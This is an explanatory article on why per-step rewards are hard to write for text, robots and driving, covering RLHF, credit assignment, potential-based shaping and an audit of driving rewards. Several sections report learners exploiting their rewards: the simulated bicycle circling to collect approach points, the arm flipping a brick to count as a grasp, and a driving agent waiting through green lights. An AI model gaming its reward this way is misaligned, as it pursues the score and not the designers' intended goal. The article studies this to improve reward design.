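# Why per-step rewards are hard to specify for text and robots, and why people compare whole outputs instead

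## What is a per-step reward, and what is the argument against writing one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward next time. Someone has to decide how to set the reward. In a game, the rules mostly settle this, since a win can count as plus one and a loss as minus one. In robotics, a designer can sometimes calculate the reward from quantities that instruments already record, such as energy use or collision rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts these cases with written text, where no rule easily captures what makes an answer good.

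For tasks like these, the usual practice is to show people two outputs, ask which is better, and train on their choices. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it arose mainly for problems that are hard to specify. It rests on the claim that nobody can easily write down what each step, such as a robot's movement or a word in a summary, is worth.

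### The vocabulary, on a robot arm and a summary

Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. Its state is the room temperature, its action is to turn the heater on or off, and its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One line of code can compute a sensible reward at every step. Most of what follows is about tasks that have no such simple rule.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm at the AI company DeepMind to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Every 50 milliseconds the program reads the *state*: the angles and speeds of six arm joints and three finger joints, where the two bricks are and how they lie, and how far each is from the point where the fingertips would meet. It then issues an *action*, which is nine numbers that set the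 speeds of the joints. One reading and one command make up a *step*. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network. An attempt lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and the complete sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*. Each step also brings a *reward*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₅₀

Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. In the simplest version of the stacking task, the reward is 1 when one brick sits on the other and 0 otherwise.

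The same terms apply to text, though they fit a little less well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For a summary at the 48-token limit, the state is the post plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The trajectory is the post with its finished summary. The model gets one reward for quality, after the summary ends, with no discounting.

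### Dense reward, sparse reward and the assignment of credit

A reward is *dense* if it gives some information at most steps, as the thermostat's does, and *sparse* if it is zero at almost every step and informative only rarely, usually at the end. The plain stacking reward and the summary's reward are both sparse.

Strictly speaking, Stiennon and colleagues did give every token a number, because they also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with. That penalty is the logarithm of a product, so it splits into one term for each token. Each term measures only how unusual the token is by the starting model's standards. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on simpler training algorithms for language models, dismisses these per-token terms as not meaningful and treats the score on the final, end-of-text token as the one that matters.

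Working out which steps caused a good or bad result is the problem of *credit assignment*, which sparse reward makes harder. Suppose a reader gives each of two 48-token summaries 6 points out of 10. In the first, 47 tokens add 0.2 points each and the other, a wrong name, subtracts 3.4 (9.4 minus 3.4 is 6). The second is bland, and every token adds 0.125. A learner given only the 6 has one equation in 48 unknowns, so it can't tell these cases apart. With a separate score for each token, it could distinguish them immediately and identify which token to change.

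A simple learner in that position spreads the credit evenly. If summaries of this post average 5 points, a 6 is better than usual, so training makes all 48 tokens somewhat more likely, including the wrong name. Training eventually corrects this, because the same summary with the right name would score 9.6 and be reinforced more strongly, but the correction takes many samples. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent case from mathematics. A model makes a mistake, notices it, recovers and reaches the right answer, and methods that look only at the outcome reward the mistake as much as the recovery.

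This matters more for longer outputs, and 48 tokens is a mild case. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem for language models, describes even credit as a crude approximation that still works on shorter trajectories. A solution to an easy school mathematics problem runs to about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged around 23,000 tokens on a set of competition problems. In one experiment with programs that repair software, an attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

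Dense rewards do not solve credit assignment. Popov and colleagues point out that whether a robot arm can stack a brick depends on how it gripped the brick several steps earlier. An immediate reward for gripping could still reinforce a grip that is wrong for stacking.

### One action or forty-eight

We can also describe writing a summary as a single step, in which the post is the only state and the complete summary is one action that earns one reward. Lambert notes that RLHF usually works this way in effect. A problem with one choice and one reward is called a *bandit*.

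| | Brick-stacking arm | Summary, token by token | Summary as one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Joints and bricks | Post and tokens so far | Post |
| Action | Nine joint speeds | Next token | All 48 tokens |
| Actions per attempt | 150 | 48 | 1 |
| What happens after an action | Physics moves the arm and bricks | The token joins the text | The attempt ends |
| Task reward | 1 while stacked, otherwise 0 | One score at the end | One score |

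*Back to Basics* defends the single-action description by arguing that nothing unpredictable happens between tokens. When the model picks a token, the only change is that the token is added to the text. The argument doesn't apply to the arm, because a brick can slip, and a policy that had fixed all 150 commands in advance could not respond.

The two descriptions of text are closer than they look. A language model's probability for a whole summary y, given a post x, is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithms add:

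log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y₄₈ | x, y₁ … y₄₇)

The basic training rule pushes the left-hand side up or down in proportion to the score. This pushes every term on the right by the same multiplier, which spreads credit evenly, as in the example above. Describing the summary token by token changes the result only if something estimates how good a half-written summary is. A *value function* does this by predicting the return still to come from a given state.

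Treating the whole summary as one action shows that a learner can have a well-defined goal without a per-step reward, but it doesn't solve the problem of per-step reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10²²⁵ possible 48-token actions, and the learner still has to work out from a single score which features of the one it tried were worth keeping.

### What "hard to specify" can mean

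The best-known statement of the difficulty is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. Its example is training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is not clear how to construct a suitable reward, which has to be "a function of the robot's sensors", and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Later work on language models took up this paper's version of learning from preferences, but the idea is older. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent papers of 2011.

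That short passage runs together difficulties that are worth pulling apart, because they call for different cures.

A reward can be hard to write as a formula. People can recognize a clean table, but a definition also has to account for crumbs swept onto the floor or a vase thrown in the bin. Summaries are the clearest case because they leave nothing to measure. The computer has every token of the post and the summary, but no one has a formula for how faithfully the summary conveys the post. For some outputs, there may be no fixed quantity to write down. *The Nature of Preferences*, Manning's outline of a chapter by Lambert, gives the example of deciding which of two poems is better, which depends on taste and context and has no correct answer.

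A reward can also be hard to measure with the available sensors, even when its formula is simple. Popov and colleagues detected a grasp by checking whether the brick was at least three centimetres above the table. In simulation, the program can look up the brick's height. They note that finding the bricks' positions on a real robot takes extra instruments. Judging the egg is presumably hard for the same reason, since a cook goes by texture and smell, while the robot may have only a camera and some joint angles.

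A reward can also be hard for a person to judge at each step, whatever formulas and sensors are available. A spectator shown one 50-millisecond command to nine joints has no basis for scoring it. The first token of a summary might be "My", which could begin a good summary or a bad one. Go separates this difficulty from the others, because the final result is easy to define and measure, but experts can disagree about the value of a single move in the middle of the board.

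Better instruments improve measurement but don't supply the missing reward formula. Human judgement helps when there is no formula, but only if people see enough of the behaviour to judge it. Comparing whole outputs addresses both the lack of a formula and the difficulty of judging a single step. It also partly makes up for missing sensors, because the person can look at the table, but the robot's policy still has to act on what the robot can sense.

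### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the case for preferences goes like this.

1. Dense reward speeds learning. A learner that gets useful information at most steps needs fewer attempts than one that hears only about the result.
2. For tasks such as summarising a post or handling objects, nobody can write a good dense reward by hand.
3. People cannot supply the reward themselves, step by step, while the learner practises.
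4. People can reliably say which of two whole outputs is better.
5. Such comparisons are enough to train the learner.

Therefore designers should collect comparisons of whole outputs instead of writing per-step rewards.

The stacking arm supports premise 1 well, but with a complication. Popov and colleagues found that the arm could not learn the full task from the sparse reward alone. It learned to stack when they added graded rewards, called *shaping* rewards, for approaching the brick, grasping it and carrying it towards the other one. But it also learned, within a million steps, when they kept the reward sparse and started each practice attempt somewhere along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The arm's trouble with sparse reward was largely that random movements never stacked a brick, so it never saw a reward to learn from. A language model already trained on human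 summaries makes passable first attempts whose scores differ, so it has differences to learn from. Premise 1 is therefore weaker for text than for robots that start from nothing, although the credit problem remains for both.

Premise 3 can mean that a person is unable to score each step, or that scoring every step would take too long. Christiano and colleagues argue the second, because their kind of learner needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and a person cannot provide rewards for all of it. At 20 commands a second, one hour of the arm's practice contains 72,000 commands, and a judge who needed a second for each would take 20 hours. The claim about time is much easier to defend than the claim about ability, but the problem it describes is also easier to avoid, since a person might score a small sample of steps and leave a trained model to score the rest.

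Premises 1 and 5 are in tension. If a single score for 48 tokens gives the learner little guidance, a verdict that one summary beats another seems to give even less, since it doesn't include by how much. Anyone who relies heavily on premise 1 has to explain how the lost detail is recovered. The phrase "learning from preferences" covers methods that differ on this point. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one or two seconds, much shorter than a whole attempt, and used their choices to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts a reward for every step. Their method still uses per-step rewards, but nobody has to write them by hand. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a reward model, but theirs scores whole summaries, so the learner again gets one number for all the tokens.

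Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because they show that comparisons would work but don't rule out something else working as well or better. Demonstrations are the obvious alternative. A learner can copy what people do, or infer from it the reward they seem to be pursuing, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Kaufmann and colleagues list the drawbacks: the same behaviour can fit many different rewards, good demonstrations may not exist, the learner struggles to surpass its teacher, and people often don't behave as they would like a machine to behave. Christiano and colleagues add that it is hard for a person to demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. These objections are stronger for robots than for summaries. Reddit users had already written summaries of their own posts, more than 120,000 of them after filtering,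 and Stiennon and colleagues trained on these before using comparisons for reinforcement learning.

A designer can also combine a written reward with a learned one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that for many tasks a person can readily write a reward that is roughly right, but the learner may then find loopholes that earn high reward in ways the designer never intended. The paper keeps the written reward and corrects it using human preferences between trajectories, because learning a reward entirely from preferences can take a lot of data. With this approach, a mediocre dense reward is still worth writing even if premise 2 is true and nobody writes a good one.

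## Why does rewarding a robot's progress go wrong?

Even a mediocre dense reward can be worth writing. For a robot that has to get somewhere or build something, the obvious choice is to give points for every step that brings the goal closer. But this gives the robot a second goal, and the behaviour that collects the most points may never reach the real one.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard example is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a particular place. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing task. At each step the program reads the angle of the handlebars, how far the bicycle is tipping, and how fast both are changing. It then picks one of nine actions, each combining a turning force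 on the handlebars with a shift of the rider's weight. The reward is −1 if the bicycle has fallen and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, but beginners fall constantly, so the program has plenty to learn from.

An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They explained that the reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

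A rough calculation shows how. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the rider earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer and nothing for getting further away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points, and then the attempt ends. Now suppose the rider goes round a circle with a radius of 30 metres. The nearest point of the circle is 60 metres closer to the goal than the farthest point, so each lap contains 60 metres of approach and 60 metres of retreat:

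(60 × 1) + (60 × 0) = 60 points per lap

After 17 laps the rider has 1,020 points, more than the whole journey would have earned, and is no closer to the goal. The laps take about 19 minutes at 2.8 metres a second, the speed in Randløv's balancing task. Riding straight to the goal earns points three times as fast, but only until the rider arrives.

A large reward for reaching the goal doesn't necessarily fix this. Klassen's slides use a smaller problem, with four positions in a row and the goal after the last one. Each move between positions costs 1 point, the move into the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point every two moves. Going straight to the goal from the first position earns 106. Without discounting, going back and forth for long enough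 earns more than any fixed total. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and going straight to the goal about 103, so going to the goal is better. With a discount factor of 0.999, they are worth about 501 and 106, so going back and forth is better. Whether the bonus does harm can therefore depend on a discount factor that the designer chose for other reasons.

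Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the fault on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Their learner started in the top left corner, earned a reward for reaching the bottom right corner, and earned an extra point for every move right or down. It got worse with practice because it learned to collect the extra points in a loop. In the same paper, a program that balanced a pole on a moving cart earned a similar bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. That bonus did less damage, presumably because repeating the move tends to keep the pole up.

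### A reward that cancels around a loop

The natural repair is to subtract points for retreat at the same rate as the learner earns them for approach. A lap of the 30-metre circle then earns 60 − 60 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. The designer chooses a *potential*, Φ, which assigns a number to every state, with higher numbers for states that seem closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

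F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal.

Set γ to 1 and take a loop from A to B to C and back to A. The shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for any loop and any choice of Φ. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns 3 extra points, but a backward move now loses 3, so a round trip loses 2 points in total, as it did without a bonus.

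The same cancellation explains why the best policy doesn't change. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because all the potentials in between cancel. If Φ is zero wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ(first state) is left. The learner doesn't choose its first state, so the returns of all policies from that state shift by the same amount, and whichever policy was best is still best.

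Klassen also sketches the proof for single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so the best action doesn't change. A matching identity holds for any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Φ must be zero at the end of an attempt, a condition that is easy to overlook. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. They add that the condition also applies when a program cuts off an attempt after a fixed time.

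*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the task. This can happen in some tasks, but the proof doesn't imply that every such reward does harm.

### Why a good potential is hard to write

Setting Φ to zero everywhere satisfies the rule but doesn't help the learner. To speed up learning, the designer needs a potential that reflects how promising each state is. In slides on the topic, Klassen identifies the ideal potential as the optimal value function, V*, which gives the return the best policy would collect from each state.

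Müller and Kudenko note that when the potential Φ equals the optimal value function V*, every optimal action earns zero and every other action earns less. The learner can then judge an action by its immediate reward, and the credit assignment problem disappears. But to write down V*, the designer has to know how well the best policy would do from every state. That amounts to already having a solution to the task, because anyone who knows this and where each action leads can pick the best action without any training.

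In practice, designers guess the potential, which is easy on a grid. In one of the experiments on Klassen's slides, each move subtracts 1 point and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. Dividing the number of squares left to cross by 0.8 gives a reasonable estimate of the points still to be lost, and the potential is minus that estimate. No one has a comparable formula for a robot arm's expected return from a particular grip on a brick.

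Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used Φ = V* on a 25-by-25 grid, with a learner that keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. The learner converged quickly when all the estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or all at −1. If the estimates start too high, every untried action looks better than the correct one, so the learner has to try them all. If they start too low, the learner can settle on a slightly wrong action it tried early.

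Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner of this type with potential-based rewards makes exactly the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates already include the potential. Shaping of this kind therefore supplies the learner's first guesses. This makes it safe, because experience eventually corrects a bad first guess, but it also limits how much shaping can do.

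Discounting causes a further oddity. Suppose a rider is 50 metres from the goal, Φ is minus the distance in metres, and γ is 0.99. Moving 0.4 metres closer earns

0.99 × (−49.6) + 50 = 0.896

and moving 0.4 metres further away earns

0.99 × (−50.4) + 50 = 0.104

Early in training, when its estimates are poor, the learner gets a positive reward for moving away from the goal, even though moving closer earns more and the totals over a complete attempt are still correct. If the potential is positive, small improvements earn a negative reward instead. Müller and Kudenko show that, with discounting, no continuous potential entirely avoids such errors.

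Potential-based shaping has also done poorly in a large test on robots. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) used 29 simulated tasks, mostly movement and two-handed manipulation. Each had a task reward, such as distance travelled or 1 for success, and a dense reward that engineers had already tuned. Policies trained on the dense reward generally did better at the task than policies trained on the task reward alone. When Lee and colleagues used the same dense reward as a potential, the advantage disappeared. This was a hard test of the method because the engineers hadn't designed these rewards as estimates of V*, but it was realistic because engineers usually have dense rewards of this sort.

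### Four rewards for stacking a brick

The Lego study by Popov and colleagues shows what happens when designers reward progress directly, without the potential-based form. The study compared four reward designs, all of which gave the arm 1.0 per step while the bricks were stacked.

| Design | Other rewards | Result with both bricks on the table at the start | Result when some attempts start with a brick in the gripper |
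|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | None | No progress | No progress |
| Grasp | 0.25 for holding the brick | Slowly learns to grasp | Some runs learn to stack |
| Reach and grasp | 0.125 for being near the brick, 0.25 for holding it | Learns to grasp much sooner, but gets no further | Better |
| Full | As above, plus rewards that rise smoothly from 0 to 0.125 while reaching and from 0.25 to 0.5 while carrying | Learns to stack | Learns faster and more reliably |

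Only the full design taught the whole task from the table. Without the smooth carrying reward, an arm that has grasped the brick earns the same 0.25 wherever it moves the brick, so the reward doesn't guide it toward the other brick. To write the carrying reward, the designers had to know the stages of the task and where the arm was likely to get stuck.

The designers also ran into several failures. Rewards for reaching and grasping sometimes produced a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. Another time, the arm held on to the brick without stacking it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. The arm also learned to flip the brick over, because the designers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Flipping it presumably raised that point high enough to count as a grasp.

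The arm that held on to its brick had a different problem from the bicycle. Suppose the arm has 100 steps left. Using the values in the table, holding the brick throughout earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. If the arm instead spends 10 steps without reward while it places the brick, and the brick stays stacked for the other 90, it earns 90 × 1 = 90. Stacking is much better under the designers' rewards, but an arm that has rarely or never stacked a brick has little or no experience of earning that larger reward. It has plenty of experience of losing 0.25 a step by letting go.

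Riding the bicycle in circles scored higher than riding to the goal, so a designer could have found that mistake by adding up the rewards. The same check would have found no mistake in the stacking reward, because correct stacking scored highest. Even then, a reward can fail if the learner can't discover the correct behaviour.

The arm needed no rewards for progress when its practice attempts started at points along the path of a controller that could already stack. Popov and colleagues ran the controller for a random number of steps, then handed control to the learner. Every training run learned the task in less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots, whereas training with the full reward and starting from the table took up to ten hours.

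The starting points had to be spread along the whole path. When attempts began only with the brick on the table or already in the gripper, the arm still learned nothing from the sparse reward. The method also needs a controller, or a person guiding the arm, that can already do at least part of the task. Someone has to provide a demonstration instead of writing a reward, which is probably worthwhile for stacking bricks.

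### Hand-tuned rewards for walking

Walking robots are a better case for hand-written rewards. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run. Their baseline reward had eight terms. Two rewarded following the commanded speed and turning rate, and the others penalized such things as jerky commands, high torque and falling over. They then added three shaping terms, for keeping the body upright, keeping it 0.6 metres high, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical. They tried these terms in both direct and potential-based form. A direct term rewards the robot at every step for being upright, while the potential-based version rewards it for becoming more upright.

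The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was much easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. When direct rewards had large weights, the robot satisfied the shaping terms but ran worse. A strong reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body leans and sways. The potential-based version was far less sensitive to the weights. It also left the robot freer to depart from the designers' guesses. The robot's average height was 0.596 metres with direct rewards, almost exactly the height the designers had picked, and 0.639 metres with potential-based rewards.

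These results also show a gap between theory and practice. Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping formula, although the learner used 0.99, because discounting the potentials made training unstable. With this mismatch, shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy exactly unchanged. Without shaping, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, and both versions of the shaping terms corrected this. If shaping had left the best policy unchanged and training had found that policy, the potential-based terms would not have corrected anything. So either shaping changed the best policy, or training without shaping didn't reach it. In the second case, a theorem about the best policy is not much help in predicting how the trained robot will behave.

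Direct rewards remain common in recent work, which often combines many of them. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, say that designers of humanoid rewards have often used more than 20 terms. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) lists at least 17 and adjusts four weights specifically for humanoids to improve their gait style. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) uses at least twelve, with weights ranging from 2.5 for following a turning command to 0.0004 for joint power. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) uses six terms just for tracking commands, and further groups of terms for gait, stability and smoothness. *SSR* (2026) divides its terms into three groups and weights each group as well as each term within it.

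Each weight is a judgement about how much of one thing is worth giving up for another, such as speed for smoothness. Designers mostly find the weights by training a robot, watching it and trying again. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) suggests that the successes with legged robots took a good deal of this trial and error and that papers often leave it out. If so, a published list of terms understates the effort that went into it.

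Long lists of rewards may not be necessary, though. Seo and colleagues trained two models of humanoid robot to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes, using fewer than ten kinds of reward and 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. They added a reward only when they needed it. The main rewards were for following the commanded speed and turning rate, and the others covered basics such as foot height, an upright torso and not falling over.

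Walking is a counterexample to the premise that nobody can write a good dense reward by hand for a physical task. It helps that a simulator can measure speed exactly at every step. It also helps that walking at a commanded speed has no end point, so the robot can't delay finishing to collect more points for progress.

Style is harder to write down. Seo and colleagues say they weren't trying to enforce a particular one. *FORGE* (2026) rewards hand positions even though the hands have almost no effect on the simplified physics in its first stage of training. The reward is meant to produce something close to a natural human arm swing, which helps in the next stage. *T-GMP* (2026) leaves style mostly to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the robot's movements from example movements. The researchers found that training then became much less sensitive to the hand-set weights, and they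 could reuse one set with little adjustment. People can easily recognize a natural gait but struggle to write a formula for it, so it is a better candidate for human judgement than speed is.

Specialists wrote most of these rewards, but Lee and colleagues also tested people with less practice. They asked twelve graduate students with varying experience of robotics and machine learning to write a reward for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it, revise the reward and repeat. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the result of the benchmark's own tuned reward, ordinary training on the students' final rewards scored 0.44. Two students had the sign of the distance term wrong, so the arm was rewarded for moving away from the cabinet. Others used terms like those in the benchmark's reward but weighted them badly. For example, one gave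 the penalty on the arm's actions a weight of 1 instead of 7.5.

A different training method made most of these rewards usable. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on the student's reward alone and another on both that reward and the task reward for opening the cabinet. Whenever the second policy was worse at opening the cabinet, the method increased the weight of the task reward. The score rose to 0.94. Rough or even mistaken rewards for progress can therefore be good enough when a program can check whether the robot has succeeded. Nobody has a check for scrambling an egg that is as simple as the one for opening a cabinet door.

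## Why do experts' reward functions for driving disagree with people?

A program can check whether a cabinet door is open, but no single check can determine whether a car has driven well. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a measure of good driving would have to cover progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The people affected include passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and the weight each deserves may differ by region.

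Even one item on the list can be hard to write down. The obvious formula for progress is the share of the route completed. Suppose one taxi service always drops passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both complete half the route on average, so the formula scores them equally, but Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the service that cancels. Combining the items is harder still, because they come in different units. One option is to convert everything into money, as governments already do for small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

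Much of a trip's value also depends on how it ends, since a car can drive smoothly for 20 minutes and then hit someone. To guide the learner earlier, designers may reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This is shaping, and it has the same risks as the bicycle's reward for approaching its goal.

### An audit of 19 papers

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving: all they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected venues that specialize in autonomous driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an attempt, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the authors.

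Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping and another two arguably did. Some rewarded overtaking or penalized any steering away from straight ahead. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers chosen for close study, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for what the designers actually wanted.

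Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the count involves some judgement. They treat a penalty for crossing into the oncoming lane as a hint about how to drive, but it could also count as part of obeying the law. Their other tests depend less on such classifications.

### A crash against a parked car

To test a reward function, Knox and colleagues took two cases that people would agree on how to rank and added up the rewards for each. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They presumed that everyone would prefer the parked car.

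They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Without it, the count is six out of eight.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how an expert's reward function can rank trips differently than people would. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress. A car that crashes halfway through a 1-kilometre trip earns 500 points for distance and 3 for its increase in speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the collision that destroys it. Its total is 501, compared with 0 for a parked car and 1,003 for a successful trip.

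All nine reward functions gave the successful trip the highest return, so a car that could reliably avoid crashing would earn the most by completing the trip. The ranking of crashes and parking matters when the car can't be sure of avoiding a crash. In thick fog, for example, a sensible person might decide not to drive.

### Finding the break-even crash rate

A reward can pass this test and still accept far too much risk. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1-kilometre trip, loses 600 points for a crash and earns nothing while parked. A successful trip earns 1,000 points, and a crash halfway earns 500 − 600 = −100, so parking correctly beats crashing. The *indifference point* is the probability of success, p, at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

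p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × (−100) = 0

This gives p = 1/11, so a car that crashes on ten trips out of eleven scores the same as a parked car, and any safer car scores better. Over those eleven trips, the car drives 1 kilometre on the successful trip and half a kilometre before each of the ten crashes. That is 6 kilometres in total, or 0.6 kilometres per crash.

For driving to break even, the crash penalty has to equal all the progress points the car earns between one crash and the next:

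| Crash penalty | Return for a crash halfway | Distance per crash at which driving breaks even with parking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 490 | None: even a certain crash halfway beats parking |
| 600 | −100 | 0.6 km |
| 10,000 | −9,500 | 10 km |
| 2,000,000 | −1,999,500 | 2,000 km |

A single point per metre looks trivial beside a penalty of 10,000, but the car earns it on every metre it drives.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk teenager drives per crash. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to represent a driver over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. The strictest, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, broke even at about 1 kilometre per crash, while the teenager drives about 2,000 times as far between crashes.

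LeTS-Drive penalises a crash at the car's average speed by about 2,300 points, but 25 successful trips of only 40 metres each make up for it. A successful trip loses about 31 points, while a parked car loses 120 for wasting time, so each success is worth about 89 points more than staying parked.

These are rough estimates, since Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and trip lengths. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But even the strictest reward would match the drunk teenager only if different assumptions changed the result by a factor of 2,000. The papers describe research projects, mostly in simulators, so the findings concern how researchers write rewards, not the safety of cars on the road.

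### The case for lenient penalties

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A program that is just starting to learn to drive crashes constantly. If the penalty is too high, the program correctly learns that, at its current skill level, it scores better by staying still, so it stops moving and gets no more practice.

*DriveMind* (2025) describes simulated cars that lost 1 point for a collision and earned nothing otherwise. They settled at speeds close to zero. This is an extreme case, because staying still is the best policy when there is no reward for progress. But a richer reward that penalized collisions most heavily also often produced overly cautious driving.

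Knox and colleagues reply that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car drives. As it improves, it earns more progress points between crashes, so the crash penalty has to grow to have the same effect, but what people want from a car doesn't change with its skill. They suggest fixing the true penalty at a level people would accept, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it gradually to the true value. Training could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well. They didn't test these methods.

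*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) complicates the argument. It gave a simulated car up to 100 points for completing its route, with reductions for faults such as speeding. A collision ended the attempt and deducted 1 point. This penalty was kept small so that, early in training, the car wouldn't score lower by driving than by staying parked. A car that crashes halfway therefore earns 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so the reward fails the audit's test. But the car that crashes also loses the chance to earn the other 50 points, which gives it a strong incentive to avoid crashing.

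This simple reward trained a much better driver than Roach, an earlier system with a more elaborate shaped reward. On a benchmark that multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, Jaeger and colleagues' car scored 64 and Roach scored 22, though their car also had 30 times as much practice. Roach's reward also had a loophole: it rewarded the car for standing still at red lights, so the car sometimes learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. A reward that accepts too much risk can therefore still be better for training than a more detailed one, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the car is safe enough to use.

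### Have later rewards improved?

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) later found much the same problems as the audit. Most of the reviewed papers add the reward terms together, which gives safety no priority over progress. Others weight the terms by hand. None adjusted the reward to the driving context, and many left out comfort. Some terms for speed or distance even reward a car for driving away from its destination. The only method the review found for validating a driving reward was the audit's set of checks, which people have to apply by hand.

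*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) makes a similar criticism and extends it to rewards written by language models, which also reduce several aims to one number. Abouelazm and colleagues did not repeat the crash calculations for newer papers, so their review doesn't show whether the proportion that fail has changed.

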